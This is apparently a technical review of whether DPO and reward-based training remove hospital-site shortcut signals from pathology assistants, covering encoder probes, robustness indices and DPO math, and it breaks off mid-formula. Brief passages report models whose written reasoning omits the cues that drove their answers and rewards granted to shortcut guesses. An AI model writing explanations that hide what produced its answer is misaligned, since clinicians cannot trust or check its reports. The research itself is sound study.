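# Does preference alignment remove shortcut features from pathology models, or only hide them behind better language?

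## How pathology assistants are built and what a shortcut is

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. More and more laboratories also scan the glass slides to produce whole-slide images, which are digital pictures of an entire slide, often billions of pixels in size. Researchers first trained neural networks on such images for single tasks, such as finding metastases in a lymph node. Pathology assistants are newer systems that take an image and a question in ordinary language and answer in text. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents PathChat, one of the best-known assistants, which works on selected regions of a slide. *SlideChat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant of the same name that takes in the whole slide.

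Images from one hospital tend to look alike for reasons unrelated to disease, and a model can rely on those similarities as a shortcut instead of using features of the tissue. Some developers finish their assistants with preference alignment, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. This step may remove the shortcut, or it may only improve the wording of the answers. The outcome depends partly on which part of the system relies on the shortcut.

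### From tissue to answer

A clinician removes a piece of tissue and puts it in a fixative, usually 10% formalin, which hardens it. The laboratory removes the water with alcohol, clears the alcohol with xylene and soaks the tissue in hot paraffin, which sets into a block. Fixing the tissue for too long can change how it takes up stain, according to the review *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Laboratories freeze some samples instead, which leaves its own artifacts.

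A technician then cuts the block into slices a few thousandths of a millimeter thick. Each laboratory chooses its own thickness, and *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* reports that 3 to 4 µm is usual in Japan and 4 to 5 µm in the United States. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut 16 thyroid samples at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm. One technician cut all the slices, which were stained in one batch and scanned on one scanner, so little except thickness varied. Thicker slices were darker and had more contrast, and the measured area of the cell nuclei grew with thickness up to about 4 µm. Pathologists use the size of nuclei in diagnosis, so a difference in how laboratories cut tissue can be mistaken for a biological difference.

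The slice is nearly transparent until the laboratory stains it. Hematoxylin turns the nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns the surrounding cytoplasm pink; together they are called H&E. The depth of color depends on staining time. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* (2024), a test film's stain uptake rose linearly with staining time (r = 0.99), and the same method detected variation within and between staining machines. The manufacturer, lot and age of the reagents also affect the color, according to the review *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*.

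Scanning is the last step, and it can change the image's color. Xu and colleagues give the example of a set of breast cancer slides whose images had a pink cast from one scanner and a purple cast from another, although the tissue and stain were the same.

Fixation, cutting, staining and scanning each leave a mark. Hospitals tend to keep the same routines and machines for years, so the marks recur across their slides. These marks form the site signature, where "site" means the hospital, laboratory or biobank a slide came from. The software used afterwards treats every slide alike, so it can preserve or lose this signature but does not add one of its own.

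A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process in one piece, so SlideChat's software cuts it into square tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. A typical diagnostic slide yields tens of thousands of tiles. An encoder turns each tile into a list of numbers, called the tile's features. PairSlide, a model with the same design from *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses an encoder called CONCH that produces 512 numbers per tile. A second, much smaller network adjusts each tile's features based on the other tiles on the slide. A projector then converts the features into the numerical format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted features and the question, and writes its answer piece by piece.

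The language model receives the slide only as those 512 numbers per tile, not as pixels. A feature of the slide, such as the tint of the stain or the shape of the nuclei, can influence the answer only if those numbers encode it.

In whole-slide assistants the encoder is also usually frozen, meaning that later training stages leave it unchanged, because updating it through tens of thousands of tiles per slide is impractical at scale. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the later parts can reweight a site signal that the encoder has put into the features, but cannot remove it. This is right about the encoder's output, but it seems too strong for the system as a whole. A projector could in principle learn to discard whatever part of the features carries the stain, so the signal would never reach the language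 model.

### Shortcut features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps a model do well on test data that resemble the training data but fails on systematically different data.

Suppose a cancer center contributes 100 slides with a purple stain, 90 of which show cancer, and a screening clinic contributes 100 slides with a pinker stain, 10 of which show cancer. The rule "purple means cancer" is right on 180 of the 200 slides, even though it ignores the cells. Holding out a random fifth of the slides for testing will not expose the rule, because those slides come from the same two places and the rule scores about 90% on them too. If a model that learned this rule is then used at a third hospital with a purple stain and a 10% cancer rate, it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

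The rule needed both a visible signature and a difference in patients between the sites. The signature is an artifact, but the difference in patients is often real. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found that tumor stage varied from site to site in all six cancers they examined. If both sites in the example had sent the same share of cancers, a model could still have told their slides apart by color, but color would not have helped it predict cancer.

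Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in radiology. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scans, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

A site shortcut depends on the image, but an assistant can also answer from the question alone, for instance by naming the most common diagnosis for the organ. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues consider this use of prior knowledge legitimate because pathologists also start from base rates, but they want to measure it separately from the information the model gets from the slide.

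### Training stages

Encoder pretraining comes first and uses a very large number of images, mostly without labels. UNI, the encoder on which PathChat builds, trained on more than 100 million tiles from over 100,000 slides. The method, self-supervised learning, typically trains a network to give similar features to two altered views of the same image. The training includes no information about which differences between images matter for diagnosis. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) suggests that encoders may encode which institution a slide came from because self-supervised training tends to capture every difference between images, diagnostic or not. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found a substantial influence of the medical center in all the encoders they tested. Developers can reduce this influence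 in the encoder itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against these biases makes the encoder more robust.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the assembled system to reproduce given answers. To prepare SlideChat for SFT, Chen and colleagues trained only its projector and small slide-level network on about 4,200 slide captions. They then trained those parts and the language model on roughly 176,000 questions with answers. They call the caption stage "cross-domain alignment", but the term refers to matching image features with words, not to preferences. PathChat's training followed a similar sequence and ended with about 457,000 instructions. Lu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also learns from people's judgments of answers, only as a future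 step that might reduce made-up statements.

Preference alignment starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question, an image, a pair of answers and a judgment of which answer is better. The judgment can come from a pathologist, another model or an answer key. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this directly from the pairs, without a separate model to score answers, and measures change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For example, a pair might contain "invasive carcinoma, with irregular glands and enlarged, dark nuclei" and "this looks like cancer". Both answers give the same diagnosis, so the preference can only concern the description.

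Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer does not need such pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train the model in *Patho-R1*, after continued pretraining on 3.5 million image-text pairs and supervised fine-tuning on 500,000 examples with written-out reasoning. The reinforcement learning stage used 10,000 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the model writes several responses to each question, and a program checks whether each response chooses the correct letter and follows the required layout. A response earns 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Training then favors responses that score above the average for that question. The program checks that the reasoning is in the right place but does not score its content.

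Papers often call both methods alignment, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do, but the difference matters for shortcuts. A judge who likes detailed descriptions of the tissue can push a model to write them whether or not they reflect what produced the diagnosis. A program that checks the answer letter puts no such direct pressure on the prose, but it rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. A correct guess based on stain color, or on the question alone, earns the full reward. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewarding guesses from the question alone may explain why some models trained this way make so little use of the slide.

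### Data sources

Four collections of slides turn up again and again in this research:

- TCGA, The Cancer Genome Atlas, holds over 20,000 slide images from 24 tumor types. Hundreds of sites contributed, and each slide's barcode contains a code for its site, which makes the collection convenient for studying site signatures.
- CAMELYON16 consists of 400 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, and the usual task is to find metastases.
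- CPTAC, from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium, covers several cancer types and often serves as an outside test for models that trained on TCGA.
- BCNB, the Early Breast Cancer Core-Needle Biopsy dataset, covers 1,058 patients. Chen and colleagues turned its labels into multiple-choice questions on seven tasks.

TCGA is the main source of slides for whole-slide assistants, and Zhang, Kang and colleagues name BCNB and CPTAC as the only widely used alternatives. Training and test slides therefore often come from the same sites unless someone deliberately separates them.

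### Three meanings of "removed"

When a developer reports that training removed a shortcut, the site signal could be absent, unused or merely hidden.

A signal is absent if no method could recover the hospital from the features. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the hospital from the frozen features. A successful probe proves that the features contain this information, but a failed one is weaker evidence that they don't, since a more flexible classifier might still find it.

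A model may encode a signal in its features without using it to reach an answer, a distinction Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) draw for patient characteristics in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example. Probes recovered the patient's sex from X-ray features with an AUROC of 0.942 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), yet sex contributed less than 0.001 on average to the prediction of findings. The analysis covered only linear use, so it could have missed a nonlinear influence. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, tests for use more directly by deleting a property from the features and measuring how performance on the model's main task changes. A signal that appears unused in such a test is still in the features,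 and later fine-tuning on data in which the site predicts the diagnosis could lead the model to use it.

A signal is hidden when it still affects the answer but the text gives no sign of it, so a reader may well think it has been removed. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked general vision-language models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, and added cues such as a thicker box around one of them. When these cues influenced the answers, the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned them. Likewise, a pathologist who reads "irregular glands and enlarged, dark nuclei" cannot tell from those words whether the glands or the stain produced the diagnosis.

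If an assistant's encoder is frozen, preference alignment does not change the tile features, so any site signal a probe could detect in them before alignment is still there afterwards. Alignment can change only how much the later parts of the system use that signal and how the answer is worded.

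## What a preference loss can change in theory

Preference alignment can make an assistant rely on a site signal more, less or as much as before, depending on the training loss and the pairs of answers used.

### The DPO loss

For a single pair of answers, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

and training minimizes the average over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

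- x is the input, which here is a slide and a question about it.
- w is the preferred answer (the winner) and l is the rejected one (the loser).
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the winner, and π_ref(w|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.
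- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All logarithms are natural.

The expression inside σ is called the margin. It is positive when training has raised the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's. Before the first training step, the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

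Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method gives each answer y a reward r(x, y) and maximizes the reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best model under this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that contains only Z(x). The chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same x, so the Z(x) term cancels.

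Unlike pairs that vary the slide, ordinary preference pairs contain two answers about the same slide, so the loss never compares one slide with another. The loss can fall because the model gets better at telling which answer fits the slide, or because it favors a kind of answer that is preferred on most slides, which requires no image at all.

Suppose the more detailed answer is preferred in 90% of pairs. A model that ignores the slide and favors detail minimizes its average loss by giving the more detailed answer a margin of ln 9, about 2.2. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.33 and the model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, although it is no better at interpreting the tissue. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has learned any pathology.

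A site shortcut depends on the combination of slide and answer. Both answers in a pair are for the same slide, so the stain alone cannot favor either one. But one answer may be site-typical, meaning it is the usual answer for slides with that stain, and a model with a site shortcut gives that answer extra probability. For the purple slides from the cancer center described earlier, the site-typical answer is "cancer".

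### How a spurious feature gains weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a log-linear model, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of features and gives it a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Core features determine which answer is better, while spurious features may correlate with the preferred answer in the training data but do not make it better. In pathology, how well an answer fits the tissue would be a core feature, and how typical it is of the site would be a spurious one.

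With these assumptions, DPO becomes logistic regression. The margin is β times the change in each weight since the reference model, multiplied by the difference between the winner's and the loser's features and summed over the features. A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways:

- Winners may have more of the feature than losers on average. The first training step then already raises its weight, in proportion to the average difference.
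- The feature may be correlated with a core feature across pairs. Training can then misattribute part of the core feature's effect to it, even if winners and losers have equal amounts of it on average.

With one feature of each kind and small margins, their general solution reduces to

change in spurious weight = (2/β) · (C·m_s − K·m_c) / (C·S − K²)

Here m_c and m_s are the average differences in the core and spurious features, C and S are the averages of the squared differences, and K is the average product of the two differences. If K is zero, only the first route remains. If m_s is zero, the second route changes the spurious weight in the direction opposite to the sign of K, so a correlation can raise or lower that weight.

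The change is zero if C·m_s equals K·m_c, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues treat as an exceptional coincidence. This equality also covers an important case, in which the judgments follow the logistic formula and depend only on core features that the model can measure perfectly. With unlimited data, logistic regression then gives the spurious feature no weight, however strongly it correlates with the core ones. The spurious feature gains weight when it carries information about the winner that the model's core features miss. That is likely in pathology, because an encoder's features capture the tissue imperfectly and knowing the hospital helps supply the missing information.

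Once a spurious feature has gained weight in this way, more preference pairs from the same hospitals only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues split the loss at deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and an error from the change in conditions, which doesn't. The second error does harm only if the feature's relation to good answers changes, for example when the assistant moves to a new hospital.

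They also tested this with a small neural network on artificial data. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's blog post about the work, reports that this figure stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Winners and losers can differ on average even without a biased judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data in which a larger language model writes every winner and a smaller one writes every loser. If a feature appears in 90% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's, someone who saw only that feature could pick the winner 80% of the time (½ + ½ × 0.6). This gap comes from the models themselves, so it does not average out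 over more pairs. Fine-tuning a small language model on pairs from one such source lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 0.14 points, averaged over the sources tested. The original data, with answers from many models ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.80 points.

Their condition for good data is that no spurious feature predicts the winner better than chance. They point out that a feature can meet this condition overall and still violate it within each type of question. The same problem could easily arise with hospitals. If "cancer" wins in 80% of the pairs from one hospital and 20% of an equal number from another, it wins in half of all pairs. But a model that can tell the hospitals apart can still learn the site shortcut of favoring a different answer at each. Balancing the diagnoses over the whole dataset is therefore not enough to prevent this shortcut.

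### Ties

The remedy that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose is to add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. The core features are the same in both answers, so only the spurious weights affect the margin m. With both labels equally likely, the average loss is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The average loss on a tied pair is smallest when the margin m is 0, where it equals 0.69. At m = 2 it is 1.13, because the loss from being confidently wrong outweighs the gain from being confidently right. Training on ties therefore pulls the margin toward zero.

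The size of the effect depends on how many ties there are and how much the spurious features vary within them. Suppose ties make up 30% of the data and have five times as much spurious variance as the ordinary pairs. In the simplest version of the model, the change in the spurious weights is at most 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or 32%, of what it would be without ties. This bound also assumes that no ties accidentally strengthen the correlation route.

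To test ties in a language model, the team fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age only correlated with quality. Accuracy in three tests was as follows:

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
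|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie with a margin of zero has no effect on training, and that ties with larger margins have a larger effect. In the paper's hotel experiment, training on the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

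Ties look harder to make for pathology than for hotels. For a shortcut based on wording, a developer can make a tie by changing an answer's length or style while keeping the diagnosis. A site shortcut affects the diagnosis itself, and two different diagnoses of one slide are seldom equally good. Possible ties include two equally wrong diagnoses, only one of which is typical of the site, or two diagnoses between which expert pathologists split evenly. Someone would also have to judge the answers equal without being influenced by the site. In the discussion below the blog post, the team accepts that ties cannot correct the judges' own errors.

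A further limit, more important for the question of removal, is that the margin in DPO measures change from the reference model. A margin of zero on a tie means the model prefers one answer exactly as much as the reference model did, so it may still not be indifferent. Every tie has a margin of zero at the start of training, so ties have no effect until the ordinary pairs move the spurious weights. According to the blog post, training on ties pushes spurious weights to zero. For DPO, this is true only of the change in those weights, unless the reference model's spurious weights were already zero.

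The hotel experiments don't test this limit, because their reference model hadn't previously been trained on the misleading hotel data. A pathology assistant is usually aligned after supervised fine-tuning on slides in which site and diagnosis are correlated, so its reference model may already use site as a shortcut for predicting diagnosis.

### An example with three sets of pairs

A small calculation with invented numbers, not taken from either paper, shows how much the reference model matters. In each pair of answers, one fits the tissue better and one is typical of the site, and these may be the same answer. The better-fitting answer wins in 90% of pairs. The site-typical answer wins in 80%, 50% or 20% of pairs, depending on how the developer built the dataset. The two features are independent given the winner, and β is 1.

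Because of this independence, the log-odds from the two features add. The best change in the tissue weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or 2.20, in all three datasets. The best change in the site weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39, in the first dataset, ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 in the second and ln(0.2/0.8) = −ln 4 in the third. These values are exact for unlimited data. The small-margin formula above would give 0.56 instead of 1.39 for the site weight in the first dataset, because the margins here are too large for it.

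Now suppose that the reference model starts with a weight of ln 4 on both tissue and site. The last two columns show how the aligned model would choose between two answers:

| Site-typical answer wins in | Change in site weight | Final site weight | Picks the better-fitting answer when the site favors the other | Picks the site-typical answer when the tissue favors neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
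| (before alignment) | – | 1.39 | 50% | 80% |
| 80% of pairs | +1.39 | 2.77 | 69% | 94% |
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 1.39 | 90% | 80% |
| 20% of pairs | −1.39 | 0 | 97% | 50% |

In the first dataset, alignment doubles the site weight, but the tissue weight grows even more, so the model does better on slides where tissue and site conflict. A developer who looked only at those slides might conclude that alignment had reduced the shortcut. But on slides where the tissue is ambiguous, the model now follows the site 94% of the time, up from 80%.

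The balanced dataset leaves the site weight unchanged. The site matters less than before when the tissue evidence is clear, and just as much when it isn't. Adding ties to the first dataset would bring its result closer to the balanced dataset's, with a final site weight between 1.39 and 2.77 however many ties were added. In the third dataset, ties would pull the site weight back up toward its starting value.

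The same applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the formula for the best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reward does not depend on the site, that factor leaves the reference model's bias toward site-typical answers in place.

### Pairs that correct the shortcut

Only the third dataset removes the reference model's reliance on the spurious feature. The blog post calls such pairs "aimed preferences", meaning that the better answer has less of that feature. If a developer builds pairs in the obvious way, making one per slide with the correct diagnosis as the winner and the other diagnosis as the loser, the dataset favors the shortcut even though every label is correct. In the earlier example of 200 slides, the rule "purple means cancer" is right 180 times, so the site-typical answer wins in 90% of pairs.

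A better method is to let the model answer first and use its own mistakes as the rejected answers. A model that follows the color rule misdiagnoses the 10 benign purple slides and the 10 cancerous pink ones, which gives 20 pairs in which the correct answer is preferred to the site-typical one. This method gives alignment its best chance of removing the shortcut. The developer doesn't need to know that color is the problem, because the errors identify the relevant slides. The method does require reliable diagnoses for those slides and enough slides on which the shortcut fails, and a hospital that contributed only cancers would provide no such slides.

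Corrective pairs can also overcorrect. If the site-typical answer won in only 10% of pairs, the site weight in the example would change by −2.20 and end at −0.81, and the model would avoid whatever diagnosis was common at the site. If it never won, the loss would have no minimum, and the weight would keep falling as long as training continued. The blog post notes that aimed preferences in general have no natural stopping point, whereas ties stop having an effect once the margin is zero. The 20% in the example works only because it exactly offsets the reference model's weight. A developer would not know that weight in advance, so they would have to measure the model's reliance on the site during training and stop when it was close to zero.

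### Whether a frozen encoder rules out a cure

All of this assumes that the later parts of an assistant can stop using the site signal, but Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue that they can only reweight it. Whether that argument holds depends on how the features store the information. Suppose an encoder describes each tile with two numbers, one for the shape of the nuclei and one for the tint of the stain. A projector can reweight the tint to zero, and the tint then has no effect on the answer. The projector can also remove the tint if the numbers are mixed in a recoverable way. For example, if the first number is the darkness of the nuclei plus the tint and the second is the tint alone, the projector can subtract the second from the first.

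The argument of Zhang, Kang and colleagues does hold when the mixed signals can't be separated. If the encoder provides only the sum of the nucleus and stain signals, a dark nucleus with a pale stain and a pale nucleus with a dark stain can produce the same number. No later layer can distinguish the two cases from that number alone, so it can avoid the stain's influence only by also discarding the information about the nucleus. Other tiles from the same slide may help, since a network that sees all of them could estimate the overall tint and correct for it. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per tile, so some of the site signal is probably separable and some may not be.

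Even when the later parts of the model can ignore the site, they learn to do so only if training penalizes relying on it. Pairs built from site-driven errors do this, but balanced pairs and ties do not if the reference model already relies on the site. If training on the error-based pairs succeeds, the model stops using the site signal, although the signal remains in the features.

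## Hospital signals in image features and their effect on diagnoses

A site shortcut arises only if the encoder passes on the site signal and later parts of the system use it. Researchers have tested many times whether encoders pass the signal on, but less often whether later parts use it, and those tests mostly used simple classifiers rather than assistants.

### Recovering the hospital from a slide

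Howard and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the site that had submitted a TCGA slide, separately for each of six cancers. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Guessing would give 0.5. The sites differed in color and, in breast cancer slides, in every measure of texture that the team calculated.

Hospitals treat different patients, so the network could have relied on differences in the patients' biology instead of the laboratory's work. In one of two checks, Howard and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from clinical data alone, such as age, ancestry and tumor stage. It scored only 0.623 on average. For squamous cell lung cancer it scored 0.511, compared with 0.964 for the network trained on images.

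They also simulated a second site using 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They picked 23 slides to represent the second site and made them differ from the rest in biology, in staining or in both. For the biological difference they used tumors without estrogen receptors, which look different under the microscope. The more of these tumors the 23 slides contained, the more easily a network picked the slides out. When a larger share of the 23 slides also had an artificial stain change, the number of these tumors no longer made a consistent difference. With the stain change on all 23, the AUROC was 1.00.

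The team concludes that artifacts explain most of the site recognition. The simulation only partly supports this. It shows that a uniform stain change would be enough to produce such scores, but real sites may differ in other ways. The clinical comparison seems like stronger evidence, although clinical records omit much of what a tumor looks like.

A network can pick up a hospital's signature without any training on tissue. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) extracted features from 8,579 TCGA slides with two networks of the same design, one trained to classify everyday photographs and the other, KimiaNet, trained to tell 30 cancer types apart on TCGA slides. They then trained a small classifier on the features to identify which site each slide came from, among the 24 sites with the most slides. It was right 70% of the time with the photograph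 network's features and 86% with KimiaNet's.

Training on cancer types therefore made the site easier to recover, although site was not part of the task. The team suspects that KimiaNet learned to recognize sites because this helps it predict the cancer, since 57 of the 141 sites in the data contributed only one cancer type. To check whether KimiaNet's features were simply revealing the cancer type, which narrows down the site, the team repeated the test within each cancer type. The features still gave higher accuracy in every one, by 14 percentage points on average. The study did not test another possibility, that any training on tissue might make a network more sensitive to all visible differences between slides, including those between sites.

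### Probes of current encoders

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, probed nine encoders, including UNI, on tiles from two datasets: squamous cell lung cancers from five TCGA sites, and CAMELYON16, which contains lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Each dataset covered a single disease, so the type of cancer could not reveal the site. The team sampled about 50,000 tiles per site and never put tiles from one patient in both the training and the test data. With most encoders, a linear probe identified the correct site for over 90% of the lung cancer tiles, compared with 20% by chance. On CAMELYON16 it was almost always correct.

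A linear probe can find a signal that is faint compared with everything else in the features. So the team also used a nearest-neighbors classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among the five training tiles with the most similar features. This classifier learns no weights, so it works well only if the site has a large effect on the distances between tiles. Its accuracy was above 75% on the lung cancers and above 90% on CAMELYON16 for most encoders. Much of the site information lay in the few directions along which the features vary most. For UNI, which produces 1,024 numbers per tile, the top ten of these directions predicted the site almost as well as all the features.

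In another test, the team measured distances from one tumor tile to tiles on other slides. Tumor tiles from the other hospital were about as far away as normal tiles from the same hospital. The team acknowledges that unknown biological differences between the hospitals' patients could explain part of the signature.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen compared how well the same features identify medical center and cancer type, using 2,000 TCGA tiles from five centers and five cancer types. Across ten encoders, a linear probe identified the center with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. Cancer type is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because some tiles contain too little detail to show it.

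They also tested a small model that its developers had designed for robustness. It identified the site in only 69% of cases, but it also had the lowest accuracy on cancer types, at 49%. A low score on a site probe is an improvement only if the features still describe the tissue well, because an encoder that gave every tile the same numbers would reveal nothing about either the site or the tissue.

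Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested two encoders relevant to assistants: CONCH, which supplies the tile features for SlideChat and PairSlide, and TITAN, which produces features for a whole slide at once. On 6,756 TCGA slides, linear probes identified the site code with an average AUROC of 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. Slides from different patients also had more similar features if they shared a site code. Average similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.85 for CONCH and from 0.23 to 0.74 for TITAN, where 1 means that two sets of features point in the same direction.

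These figures probably overstate the site signature. Dehkharghanian and colleagues explain that a TCGA site code stands for a combination of hospital and cancer type. Code 02, for example, means glioblastomas, a type of brain tumor, from MD Anderson. A probe that recognized only brain tissue could rule out most of the other codes, and two slides with the same code look alike partly because they show the same cancer. Howard and colleagues and Kömen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing sites within one cancer type. Their results are about as high, so there is little doubt that the features contain a strong site signal.

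### The robustness index

Probes show only that the site signal is present. Nearly every encoder captures both the hospital and the tissue, so researchers have looked for a way to measure which influences the features more.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen proposed the robustness index for this purpose. It looks at each tile's nearest neighbors, meaning the tiles with the most similar features. Their version is

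index = (neighbors of the same class) / (neighbors from the same site)

where "class" is the type of tissue or cancer. They used 50 neighbors per tile and added up each count over all tiles. A value above 1 means that tissue has more influence than site.

A neighbor with the same class and the same site counts in both the numerator and the denominator, although there is no way to tell which of the two made it similar. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, leave such neighbors out. Their benchmark, PathoROB, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, uses

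index = (same class, other site) / [(same class, other site) + (other class, same site)]

This version runs from 0, where site dominates completely, to 1, where tissue does. The following invented counts for a single tile show how the two versions can differ:

| 50 nearest neighbors | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same site | 25 | 40 |
| Same class, other site | 10 | 2 |
| Other class, same site | 15 | 8 |
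| Other class, other site | 0 | 0 |
| De Jong's index | 35/40 = 0.875 | 42/48 = 0.875 |
| PathoROB's index | 10/25 = 0.40 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

De Jong's index is the same for both encoders, but PathoROB's is half as high for encoder B because only 2 of its 10 informative neighbors match the tile's class. The 40 neighbors that share both class and site pull de Jong's index toward 1 regardless of the other ten. The two indices always agree on whether tissue or site dominates, because de Jong's is above 1 exactly when PathoROB's is above 0.5.

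Of the ten encoders de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

PathoROB covers about 100,000 tiles from 34 sites and 28 tissue classes. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the team found weaknesses in all 20 encoders it tested, and probes identified the site with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders and a correlation of 0.692 between an encoder's score and the amount of data it was trained on. Encoders that learn from images and text together, such as CONCH, scored among the highest.

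This may not conflict with the 2024 study, in which newer encoders with more training data generally had stronger site signatures, because the two studies measured different things. A probe measures whether the site is recoverable at all, and the index measures the site's influence relative to the tissue's. More training data could strengthen both the site and tissue signals, but strengthen the tissue signal more.

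### Newer scores and a newer measure

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) recalculated PathoROB's index for 20 encoders on three of its datasets. The table shows five of these encoders, with accuracies from nearest-neighbor classifiers on the lymph node tiles.

| Encoder | Accuracy, tumor or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Index, lymph nodes | Index, four cancers in TCGA | Index, esophagus |
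|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

UNI and Virchow2 distinguish tumor from normal tissue almost equally well, but their indexes on the same tiles are 0.11 and 0.81. A developer who chose an encoder by diagnostic accuracy would miss this difference. The index also depends heavily on the dataset, so a single score for an encoder is hard to interpret without knowing which slides were used.

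Site signal can remain even when the index is high. GenBio-PathFM had the highest index on the esophagus tiles, at 0.96, but a nearest-neighbors classifier still identified the correct site out of three for 54% of them, compared with 33% for guessing.

Grisi and colleagues also found that the index is flawed because it compares encoders on different sets of tiles. Following PathoROB's procedure, they looked at the 11 nearest neighbors of each lymph node tile. About nine in ten of these neighbors shared both the tile's class and its site, and the index ignores such neighbors. A tile counts only if the index uses at least one of its 11 neighbors. Fewer than 10% of the tiles counted for UNI, and the highest share for any encoder was 46%.

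Their alternative gives every tile a score of its own:

margin = (a − b) / (a + b)

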